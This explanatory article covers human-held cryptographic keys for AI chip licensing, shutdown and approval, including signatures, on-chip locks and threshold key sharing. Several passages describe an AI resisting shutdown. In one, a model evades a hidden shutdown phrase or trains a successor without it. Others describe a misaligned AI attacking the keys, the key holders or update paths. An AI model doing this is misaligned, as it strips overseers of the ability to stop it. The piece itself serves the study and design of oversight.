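# Human-held keys for AI shutdown, chip licensing and deployment approval

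## What is a human-held key, and what could it control?

A human-held key is a secret needed for an artificial intelligence (AI) system or its chips to run or go into use. People keep the secret themselves or in devices that only they can operate. It is usually a very large number that they use to sign electronic messages, and a machine checks the signatures. Since early 2024, some researchers have proposed using such keys to keep the most powerful AI systems under human control.

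Suppose a data centre has ten thousand AI chips. Each chip contains a lock, which is a circuit or program that counts down an allowance of work, and this week's allowance runs out on Friday night. On Thursday, five officials in different cities review the operator's request for another week. If at least three approve, their devices together produce a signed message, called the licence, which the operator loads into the chips. If fewer than three approve, the allowance reaches zero on Friday and the chips stop without anyone having to send an order or enter the building.

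The case is invented, but its parts come from published proposals. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a sample licence that lets one chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He suggests that two-thirds of a group of approved regulators might have to sign it. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, comes closest to the whole arrangement in *d/acc*. He would let industrial AI hardware run only if three major international bodies all signed once a week, and at least one of them would need to have no military ties.

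### How a lock can check a key it does not contain

A keypad lock has two weaknesses. It must store the code, or something derived from it, to check what a visitor types, so a burglar who takes the lock apart may learn something useful. Anyone who overhears the code once can also reuse it.

Digital signatures remove both. The key holder has a private key, which is a secret number used to make signatures, and a matching public key, which is a number used to check them that the holder can safely publish. Each signature is another number, computed from the private key and the message being signed.

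RSA, one of three signature methods that the US standards institute NIST describes as approved on its page *Digital Signatures*, has the easiest arithmetic to follow. Suppose the key holder picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. The public key is 55 together with the number 3. The holder uses the two primes to work out the private key, 27, which fits because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. A hash function, a public recipe that turns any text into a number, reduces the message to, say, 2. To sign, the holder raises 2 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 18. To check the signature, the lock cubes 18 to get 5,832, divides by 55 and finds a remainder of 2. That matches the message's hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody altered the message so that it hashed to 3, the same signature would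 fail.

The check doesn't use the private key, 27. Anyone can split 55 into 5 and 11 and so recover that key, but real RSA keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a way to split their product in a reasonable time on existing computers. Proposed chip locks mostly use a more compact method based on elliptic curves. It relies on a different hard problem, but the private key still signs and the public key still checks the signature.

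In the design Petrie (2025) describes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the chip holds only the public key, so an attacker who scans the circuit finds no secret to extract. The attacker may still try to alter the lock or cut it out, which is an engineering problem separate from the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likens licences to "temporary passwords", and it is right that they expire. But a stolen password works for anyone who types it, while a thief gains nothing by copying a licence made out to one chip for one use.

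According to NIST, a digital signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. It does not show whether the signatory understood the message or felt free to refuse.

### Shutdown, chip licensing and approval

The simplest use of a human-held key is to shut down an AI system. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson imagines developers training a model with a failsafe so that, if it ever starts killing people, someone can give it the instruction ROSEBUD456 and it will switch itself off. The developers would hide this behaviour in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so thoroughly that the model could not find the phrase by examining itself.

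Most ways of stopping an AI don't involve a key. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, on how to do it at a local level: "You literally unplug a cable." Keys are worth considering when nobody can reach the cable, or when people want to be sure that no single person can plug it back in.

Chip licensing controls a model indirectly, by limiting the chips it runs on. A licence lets a chip do a set amount of computation of any kind, and the lock halts or slows the chip when that amount is used up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a pause button with which governments or international bodies could halt large-scale AI development after the hardware has left the factory. Whether a regulator can stop individual chips depends on the wording of the signed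 message. Petrie's licences each name one chip, so a regulator can cut off a smuggler without affecting anyone else. Buterin instead proposes weekly signatures that name no device, which would make it impractical to authorise one machine without authorising all of them. He sees this as protection against exemptions for armies.

Keys could also control approval, with their holders signing off on a particular training run or model release. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes chips that would start processing a workload only after every signatory had signed it. The signatories could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described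 a version for releases, in which a developer could deploy a model only after it had scored above some threshold on a safety evaluation. Approval requires far more information than licensing chips, for which an official may only need to know who owns them. To approve a training run, an official has to know what the run is for and how risky it looks, and Sastry and colleagues point out that some of those details are commercially or personally sensitive.

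### Keys needed to stop and keys needed to continue

Aaronson's phrase and the Thursday licence are both human-held keys. The phrase is a stop key, which people must use to halt an AI, so the AI keeps running if the holders lose it. The licence is a continue key, which people must use to keep an AI running, so losing it makes the AI stop.

| What happens | With a stop key | With a continue key |
|---|---|---|
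| The holders lose the key, or somebody destroys it | The AI keeps running | The AI stops when the last licence runs out |
| Somebody blocks the message | The AI keeps running | The AI stops when the last licence runs out |
| The holders cannot agree | The AI keeps running | The AI stops when the last licence runs out |
| Somebody steals the key | The thief can halt the AI | The thief can keep the AI running |

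An adversary that wants the AI to keep running only has to block the stop key's command. Aaronson acknowledges that a model could get around the hidden shutdown phrase in his own example without knowing what it is. The model could wrap itself in code that catches and overwrites anything resembling the phrase, or it could train a second AI that shares its aims but lacks the hidden command. Blocking messages fails against a continue key because the AI needs a valid signature to keep running. The adversary has to obtain that signature, defeat the lock, or find chips that have no lock.

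This asymmetry is why most chip proposals rely on a dead man's switch, a lock that stops the system when approval stops arriving. Petrie adds the practical reason that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations that their owners have shielded and disconnected from the internet. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a keep-alive message that must reach every data-centre chip once a minute.

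The drawback of a continue key is that an accident, such as a cut cable or a mislaid token, stops the chips just as a vote to stop them would. How much this matters depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences last a week, the chips may run for up to a week after the holders decide to stop them. If licences last a minute, a two-minute outage halts legitimate work everywhere. Petrie leans towards days, so that engineers have time to restore communications by satellite or, if necessary, by carrying storage devices to the site. But owners could save up licences instead of using them, as Petrie warned in his earlier paper, and the chips could then keep running until the whole stockpile ran out.

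Protecting the private key from destruction also makes it easier to steal, because keeping backups in several places gives a thief more places to try. Anyone who steals the key can issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy permanently disables the chips.

A one-time approval fits neither column well. Until the officials sign, it works like a continue key, because the model can't be released without them. After they sign, they have no power over the model unless the approval expires. Release approval is therefore a lasting check only if it has to be renewed, and only over copies that are still locked.

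### Where the secret sits

The word "key" suggests an object that somebody carries or a code that somebody remembers. A code like ROSEBUD456 would be easy to remember, and nobody can physically steal it if it is kept only in memory. But the holder can forget it, die without passing it on, or easily reveal it, and anyone listening when the holder speaks it to the machine will learn it.

People rarely memorize modern signing keys. The private key for a common elliptic-curve signature is a number of up to 78 digits. A determined person could memorize it, but nobody can do the signing arithmetic mentally at any useful speed. The holder would have to type the number into a computer, where other software might read it.

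Organisations with something serious to protect therefore tend to keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM). NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines this as a physical computing device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and does the cryptographic processing itself. The device can sign a message without the private key leaving it. HSMs are ordinary commercial equipment. The Australian government's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* mentions payment systems and digital identity among their common uses, and TechTarget's *hardware security module (HSM)* lists forms including smart cards, plug-in cards and standalone devices that never connect to a network. A smart card is small enough to serve as a personal token. The holders can also split the secret into shares held by several people, so that a quorum must act together.

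People usually hold a means of access, such as a card and a PIN or the right to enter a guarded room, rather than the key itself. A thief does not need to extract the key from an HSM if he can get the device to sign the wrong message once. An organisation can cancel a departing official's card in a minute, but it could not do the same with the key. Petrie would have the factory hardwire the public key into the chip's circuit, after which no one could change the matching private key without replacing the chip.

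### Where the idea came from

Chip licensing grew out of export control. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, smugglers evaded the rules, and analysts began to ask whether a chip could enforce a restriction after it had left the country. In January 2024 CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. According to CNAS (2024), the report introduced the concept of "on-chip governance". Petrie credits Aarne's team and a second group, led by Kulp, with the licensing scheme that he worked out in detail a few months later.

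In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed spreading control of a metaphorical "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties. They cited as precedent the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorised person acts. Both locks stay shut by default, but the comparison is weaker in other respects. A warhead can stay locked for decades, whereas a working data centre needs approval every week, and people who give approval that often may stop reading what they sign. An AI system might also be able to tamper with its own lock, which a warhead cannot do.

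Sastry and colleagues called technical enforcement of this sort "highly speculative" and offered it as a direction for research. Some of the technology it would need is already on the market. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that some firms sell operating licences that allow certain chip features to be deactivated remotely, and that iPhones use protected hardware to keep out unauthorised applications. It adds that manufacturers do not typically design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. As for a general off switch, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that "There's no actual red button that can shut off AI."

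### A lasting check or a first target

Some argue that human-held keys would be a lasting check on a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such an AI needs chips to run. If the chips require signatures, and the private key is stored in a device that only people can operate, the AI would depend on human consent however intelligent it became, because intelligence alone may not make it easy to solve the mathematical problem of forging a signature.

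The rival claim is that a misaligned AI would attack the keys first. On this view, a lock that can end the AI's existence is the most direct obstacle to whatever it wants, so it would make sense for the AI to remove the lock early, before anyone has a reason to withhold a signature. The AI would not need to break the cryptography, because it could target the people and devices around the key instead.

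Parts of both claims appear in the proposals themselves. Sastry and colleagues warn that misaligned autonomous AI systems could manipulate a remote-disable mechanism to attack human computing infrastructure, causing financial losses and possibly risks to human safety. This differs from an AI defeating the mechanism to avoid being shut down. Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He calls the hardware pause a temporary stopgap because he thinks what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Petrie mentions the discovery of power-seeking AI as a reason to want an off-switch, but the attackers in his security analysis are human, chiefly a clandestine project with a budget of about $1 billion and, in the harder case, a nation state.

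The two claims can both be true. An AI might try to take the keys immediately and fail, or it might ignore them because it has found enough unlocked chips elsewhere.

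## How would a chip refuse to run without a signed licence?

A locked chip has to check whether it has received a licence with a valid signature, and stop working if it hasn't. Phones and laptops routinely do a similar check on their software whenever they start up. It is harder to guarantee that the chip will stop, because its owner keeps it on their own premises and may have years to find a way round the lock.

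Petrie's 2025 design would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's ordinary circuitry, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that sends data left or right. When those parts stop working, the chip's calculations come out wrong.

### One licence cycle

Suppose an operator has just switched on a chip. Each block then goes through the same cycle:

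1. The block sets its usage allowance to zero, so the switch it guards doesn't work.
2. It generates a nonce, in this case a random number 128 binary digits long. The randomness comes from a loop of logic gates whose timing wavers unpredictably.
3. A controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the key holder.
4. If the key holder approves, he signs the nonce with the private key and sends back the result, which is the licence.
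5. The block checks the signature against its nonce, using the public key wired into its circuit.
6. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and the switch starts working.
7. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero, the block shuts the switch again until it receives a licence for a new nonce.

The block doesn't rely on anything outside itself. If the owner, the network or the controller loses or alters a message, the block doesn't get a licence. But the controller must keep working while the rest of the chip is locked, or no nonce could get out.

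The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie's 2024 design used a serial number instead. The chip would reject any licence whose number was not higher than the last one it had used, so it needed a memory that the owner could not reset to an earlier state. A security block that uses a nonce, by contrast, only has to hold the current one. This also makes licences hard to hoard, although an owner could still build up an allowance by requesting licences one after another unless the key holder rationed them.

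If a block happened to produce a nonce that the key holder had signed before, the owner could reuse the old licence. To estimate the risk, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That comes to 3.65 trillion licences. (His footnote gives 36 trillion, which would fit 10,000 blocks per chip.) There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a fresh one matches any earlier licence is:

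(3.65 × 10¹²) ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶

This probability is about 1 in 10²⁶, a tenth of the figure Petrie gives. The correction makes no practical difference, because even an owner who made the blocks draw a billion nonces would have only about a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of a match.

A bad random number generator is a more realistic worry, because it could repeat numbers far more often than the calculation assumes. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness and use a counter instead of random numbers in some blocks. Each licence would advance the counter by setting one antifuse, a tiny link that a circuit can close but never reopen. About 2,000 antifuses would be enough for daily licences over five years.

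The signature checker takes up most of each block. A compact elliptic-curve circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, while the random number generator may need as few as 70. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip.

### Why the chip stops by default

Petrie uses a dead man's switch because an "off" signal may never reach a hidden chip. The reset at power-on also helps against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to carry it away, and it then restarts with no allowance.

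When an honest operator's data centre restarts after a blackout, it can't do any work until the key holder has answered a fresh set of nonces, so the licensing service has to be at least as dependable as the data centres it serves.

An attacker normally needs to find only one weak point. The large number of blocks is meant to reverse that advantage, because the attacker would have to bypass thousands of separate circuits on every chip without damaging what is beside them. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must circumvent every block, but in another that the attacker must disable a majority. The number required depends on how useful a partly working chip would be. Manufacturers already sell chips with some faulty sections switched off, so the designer would have to place the blocks where losing even a few of them ruins the result.

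A chip could also slow down, rather than stop, when its licence lapses. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this kind of slowdown on a model of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. Restricting the fast memory that the chip's processors share cut performance by up to 80 per cent. Shrinking that memory mostly slowed the kind of calculation a language model does to read a prompt, and delaying access to it mostly slowed the kind it does to write an answer.

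Officials might be willing to slow chips on suspicion alone, when a full shutdown would seem too drastic. But an 80 per cent cut leaves a fifth of the speed, so an operator with five times as many chips could make up the loss on work that divides easily among them. One version that Ma and Forzani discuss takes effect only after a signed trigger from a trusted authority. That makes it a stop key, so it would be safer to tie the slowdown to an expired licence.

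### Three places to put the lock

Petrie's security blocks would have to go into new chips. His earlier design put the lock in firmware, the low-level program that runs a device, so that a manufacturer could add it to chips already in use. FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts the lock in a separate processor beside the AI chip.

| | Firmware licence | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
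|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In the chip's existing firmware | In thousands of circuits across the chip | In one guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure |
| What people must trust | The manufacturer's signing key, the start-up check and the protected memory | The chip's design, its factory and its sources of nonces | The enclosure, the processor and whoever can approve its updates |
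| Most serious kind of failure | A software flaw that works on every chip | A flaw that all the blocks share | A break in the enclosure or the one processor inside it |
| Could it go on existing chips? | Possibly | No | In some versions |

The firmware licence depends on the manufacturer's private key as well as the regulator's. At start-up, the chip checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore release a version with a different public key or no lock. Petrie notes that an attacker could steal the manufacturer's key or persuade an employee to add a back door.

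The chip must also refuse older firmware that lacks the lock. It does this with a counter that only goes up, but the counter doesn't help if someone finds a flaw in a version the chip still accepts. An owner who never installs the fix can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

Memory also limits how often licences can be issued, because the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare permanent bits in which to record used ones. If each licence takes one bit, 100 bits spread over five years allow one licence every 18 days. Regulators who wanted to be able to stop a chip sooner than that would need it to request fresh approval instead, much as the later security blocks do.

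**Security blocks** have no firmware for an attacker to replace. Physical attacks on them are also hard to repeat on a large scale, and Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, not of every single chip. However, having thousands of blocks does not protect against a mistake in their shared design. Anyone who stole the signing key or broke the signature method could also unlock every block at once.

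Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography. In one of these, the factory gives the block and the key holder the same list of 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block has picked at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the list and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. With a one-second delay after each attempt, 2²⁵ guesses would take just over a year. This is much weaker than a good signature, but it would protect the chip for a while if the signature method failed without warning.

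Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting a small cryptographic circuit against physical interference takes extra space. The objection is fair, but even if each block had to be five times larger, 10,000 of them would take up only about 2.5 per cent of an H100, and Petrie could use fewer. A bigger difficulty may be persuading chip designers to fit thousands of added circuits into a layout where every connection affects speed.

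**FlexHEG.** A security block can count operations but cannot identify their purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor that would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could examine the data and instructions passing through. It could apply more detailed rules, such as requiring a licence only for computations above a certain size. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed an approved update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This update rule would be a dead man's switch, and the people who sign the updates would decide what the chip may do.

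All this depends on keeping the owner's tools away from the processor. If somebody opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. Security companies have built similar boxes for decades, but for devices that produce much less heat. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall of the enclosure, or the wall has to conduct the heat. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say they can't estimate what an attack would cost per device.

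Passing all the chip's traffic through the processor could also slow the chip, and Ansari calls the size of the slowdown an open question. For encryption, which is one part of the job, Petrie and Aarne give a rough estimate. Encrypting an H100's fastest links to other chips would take about 3 per cent of its computing power, and encrypting the traffic to its own main memory about 11 per cent. They suggest that dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead.

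The best design depends on the attacker. A smuggler with a laboratory can work on the hardware directly, and the distributed blocks would give him the most trouble. A misaligned AI running in a data centre can attack only through software unless it recruits people. The hardwired blocks also look strongest against such an AI, since they give it very little to reprogram. The firmware licence and FlexHEG both accept updates, which let their makers repair mistakes but also give an AI a way to attack the licence check.

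### How close these locks are to working

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated on-chip off-switches "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He gave the same rating to hardware-enforced licensing and FlexHEG. His lowest category, "speculative", includes a scheme that requires several parties to sign before a training run can start.

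He also cites a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, which estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to spread. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range, allowing 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If a manufacturer started work in late 2026, these estimates imply widespread use between 2030 and 2034.

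Firmware licensing could be much quicker to develop. In 2024, Petrie guessed that a team could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He inferred from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 already had the necessary security features, though he couldn't tell how much protected memory was free. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, because the chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

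*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand, a feature licence already on sale, as a precedent. Intel On Demand shows that businesses will accept a chip that checks for a licence. It is weaker evidence about security, because someone who unlocks a banned AI cluster could gain far more than a customer who cheats Intel to get a few extra features.

The closest thing to a working lock is a small laboratory system described in *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026). It has a gate on a reprogrammable chip, between an ordinary processor and a circuit that multiplies matrices for a language model. A separate computer approves each multiplication job by encrypting its full instructions together with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole package before releasing any part of it, and accepts it only if the sequence number is higher than the last. In tests,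 the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that had been altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the release logic behaves correctly for every possible input, provided that nobody interferes with the gate's key, configuration or reset. This is stronger evidence than the tests alone, and it suggests that engineers can make the checking part of a lock very reliable. But the system was not designed to resist physical attacks, including those by an owner with tools. The gate shares a secret key with the approving computer, so anyone who extracted the key could forge approvals for that gate. The model was tiny by current standards, yet a single pass through it required 210 approvals, more than a human could give one by one.

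Neither Intel's product nor El-Hadedy's gate offers much evidence on whether a lock can withstand a determined owner for years. Ansari thinks the lock need not be unbreakable. For companies and criminal groups, breaking it should cost more than obeying the rules. For states, it may be enough that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, as in the monitoring of nuclear material. Detectable tampering would suit a treaty between governments that want to catch cheating, but it would not be enough in an emergency, when the chips have to stop before any inspector arrives.

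### Location checks and attestation

Proposals for chip licensing often include two other mechanisms that do not stop a chip by themselves. One is location checking. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own private key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's position. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but will struggle to make it seem closer.

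Ansari rates the software version of this as achievable in the near term, ahead of off-switches. He cites an estimate that setting up and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The system could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is not there, but it would not stop the chip from working.

The other mechanism is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself, such as which firmware version it is running. In licensing, people sign and the chip checks the signature. Attestation reverses these roles, so the secret signing key has to be inside the chip, where an owner might extract it and use it to sign false statements. Petrie and Aarne explain that attested software can provide evidence of how a developer used his hardware, but can't prevent him from running different software.

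Location checks and attestation both become more powerful when the key holder makes them a condition of the next licence. A chip then runs out of allowance if it fails to prove its location or its owner can't show what it has been doing. Attestation could also deal with hoarding under the 2024 design, because a regulator could ask for proof that the owner had used his old licences before issuing more.

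### Who signs?

People could not sign every licence by hand. On Petrie's figures, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, all needing two licences a day, would require 2 billion signatures daily, or about 23,000 every second. The blocks could perhaps share signatures if they had extra circuitry, but a machine would still have to do the signing. People would approve an owner, a group of chips or a period of time, and the machine would then respond to the nonces. In practice, people could control the chips only by switching that machine off.

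If the lock works, control of the chip passes to whoever can sign a licence. The block can check only that the right key signed the right nonce, not who used the key or why. Petrie's paper leaves the authorisation decision out of scope, but names domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible authorisers.

In 2024 Petrie wrote that chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have commercial reasons to avoid refusing a customer, though they could distribute the licences from their existing servers. In the simplest version, an owner would apply by email or through a web page, and the regulator might ask for the owner's identity, the chips' location and their intended use. An owner who lied convincingly would receive a genuine licence, which every block on their chips would accept.

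## How can a key be shared so that no one person can use it?

Backup copies of a key guard against loss, but anyone with a copy can sign alone, so an attacker needs to bribe, threaten or fool only one person. The usual solution is to split the key into shares that work only together.

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, there must be a separate padlock for each possible group of five, which none of the five can open but any of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 padlocks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist a single number no longer than the secret itself.

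### Splitting a secret with a straight line

Two points are enough to fix a straight line, but any number of lines pass through one point. Suppose the secret is 12, and any two of three key holders should be able to recover it. A dealer, who may be a person or a machine, draws a line that starts at 12 and picks its slope at random. If the slope is 5, the line is f(x) = 12 + 5x. Each holder's share is the height of the line at a different point, after the dealer has divided it by 17 and kept the remainder:

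- Holder 1: 12 + 5 × 1 = 17, which leaves 0.
- Holder 2: 12 + 5 × 2 = 22, which leaves 5.
- Holder 3: 12 + 5 × 3 = 27, which leaves 10.

The dealer then destroys his record of the line, but any two holders can redraw it. Between holders 1 and 3, the line rises from 0 to 10 in two steps, so its slope is 5. Its height one step before holder 1 is 0 − 5 = −5. Adding 17 to bring this into the range 0 to 16 gives the secret, 12.

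Holder 2 learns nothing from his share of 5. If the secret were 1, a slope of 2 would give him 5. If it were 0, a slope of 11 would give 22, which also leaves 5. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits his share with exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help him. (With a real signing key, an attacker could still try to work out the private key from the public one, but the share would not make that any easier.)

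The remainders are essential. Without them, holder 2 would have the number 22, and if he knew the slope was a positive whole number, he could tell that the secret was even and less than 22.

Larger quorums need curves instead of lines. Three points determine a parabola, so a 3-of-n scheme uses f(x) = secret + ax + bx², with a and b chosen at random. In general, a t-of-n scheme uses a polynomial whose highest power is t − 1 and replaces 17 with a prime number larger than the secret.

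The holders can also change their shares without changing the secret. If they lower the slope by 2, holders 1, 2 and 3 subtract 2, 4 and 6 from their shares, which gives 15, 1 and 4. (A real scheme would keep the size of the change secret too.) A thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one would calculate the wrong secret, 16. Regular refreshing therefore forces a thief to steal enough shares before the next change. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) points out that this assumes the holders erase their old shares. Two former officials who had kept theirs could still recover the secret, 12. If the factory has hardwired the matching public key into a chip, that risk remains for the life of the chip.

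### Signing without assembling the key

Splitting the key protects it only while nobody is using it. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts cards from any three executives, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Anyone who controlled the machine while it held the rebuilt key could copy it and sign later cheques without the executives.

A threshold signature avoids this, because each holder uses his share to compute part of the signature and the holders combine only the results. In the earlier RSA example, one person signed by raising 2 to the power of 27 and dividing by 55, which left a remainder of 18. Now split the private key, 27, into 10 and 17 and give one number to each of two holders:

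- The first computes 2¹⁰, which leaves 34.
- The second computes 2¹⁷, which leaves 7.
- Anyone can multiply the results to get 34 × 7 = 238, which leaves 18.

The signature is the same, but neither holder has seen the other's number, and 27 has never existed on either machine. In this simple version, both holders must sign. A scheme can let any two of three holders sign by using Shamir's method, in which the secret is a weighted sum of the shares. For holders 2 and 3 in the earlier example, the sum is 3 × 5 − 2 × 10 = −5, which becomes 12 when 17 is added. Each holder can multiply his own share by its weight, so they never have to bring the shares together.

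*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies an elliptic-curve method of this kind. In the first round, each signer picks fresh random numbers and publishes values that commit the signer to those numbers without revealing them. In the second round, each signer combines the numbers with their key share and the message to produce part of the signature. A coordinator, who doesn't need a share, adds up the parts. The method is secure as long as the attacker controls fewer signers than the quorum.

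The finished signature passes the same check as one from a single signer, so a small lock such as Petrie's security block would need only one public key and one signature checker, however many people held shares. The holders could also replace a colleague without changing the chip. But the lock couldn't distinguish a quorum's signature from one made by somebody who had the whole key, including a dealer who had secretly kept a copy. The holders can avoid using a dealer by generating the key jointly, with each contributing randomness. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation out of their main specification and describe the version with a trusted dealer in an appendix.

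Alternatively, each holder can have their own ordinary key, and the lock can count valid signatures. This method needs no dealer and shows who signed, but the lock must store every holder's public key and do more checking. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would have more room for this than a security block.

Threshold signing is well past theory, but standards bodies are still working on it. NIST finalized its first call for threshold schemes in January 2026. By October, it had listed 60 preliminary write-ups, including threshold versions of ECDSA, the signature method in Petrie's blocks, and of ML-DSA, a newer method meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST had not yet set deadlines for the full submissions.

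### How many people should have to sign?

Under a t-of-n rule, an attacker needs t holders to sign a licence. If n − t + 1 holders refuse, too few remain to sign one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising t by one means that an attacker needs one more holder and that blocking a licence takes one fewer.

Suppose a key has nine holders, any five of whom can sign together, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k holders are compromised is the number of ways to choose k holders out of nine, multiplied by 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ. Adding up the cases from five to nine gives a 0.09 per cent chance that the attacker can use the key. The chance that too few holders are available to sign is also 0.09 per cent if each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being ill, travelling or cut off.

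| Rule | Refusals that stop signing | Chance that an attacker gets a quorum | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-9 | 9 | 61% | 0.0000001% |
| 3-of-9 | 7 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7-of-9 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9-of-9 | 1 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

The 10 per cent figures are only illustrative, but they show how much more often a cautious rule can block a renewal. If the chips need a new licence every week, a 7-of-9 rule would miss two or three renewals a year, while a 5-of-9 rule would miss one about every 22 years. Giving the holders several days to respond would help a great deal. If that cut each holder's chance of missing the deadline to 2 per cent, the 7-of-9 rule would fail only 0.06 per cent of the time.

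An absent official can sign after returning, but a stolen share remains useful to the thief until the holders refresh their shares. If nobody refreshed the shares, a 10 per cent risk of compromise each year would add up over a decade.

The best quorum depends on what the key does. Suppose seven of nine holders must sign. An AI that wanted to keep running would have to obtain seven signatures if they held a continue key, but would only have to silence or win over three holders if they held a stop key, because the other six couldn't order a shutdown. A stop key therefore needs a low quorum, although that makes false alarms more likely and sabotage easier.

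Shamir noted that giving every member of a group a veto can paralyse the group. A member can also block the group without openly refusing. Brandão and colleagues note that one corrupt participant may be able to spoil a joint computation by contributing a bad part, unless the scheme can detect the misuse. They also warn against assuming that a higher threshold always improves security.

### When the holders fail together

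The percentages in the table are correct only if the holders are compromised independently. Suppose instead that all nine keep their shares in the same model of HSM, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of an attacker finding a flaw that opens every one of them. The chance of seven or more holders being compromised rises from 0.0003 per cent to just over 1 per cent, more than 3,000 times as high. Requiring all nine signatures would hardly help, because the flaw exposes all nine shares.

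Using equipment from different manufacturers reduces this risk. If three manufacturers each supplied three holders, and each make had an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that an attacker could gather seven shares would drop to about 0.012 per cent. However, the chance of a flaw in at least one make would rise to 3 per cent. One flawed make would give the attacker three holders, enough to block a 7-of-9 signature. Brandão and colleagues describe the general trade-off that more shares give an attacker more places to attack.

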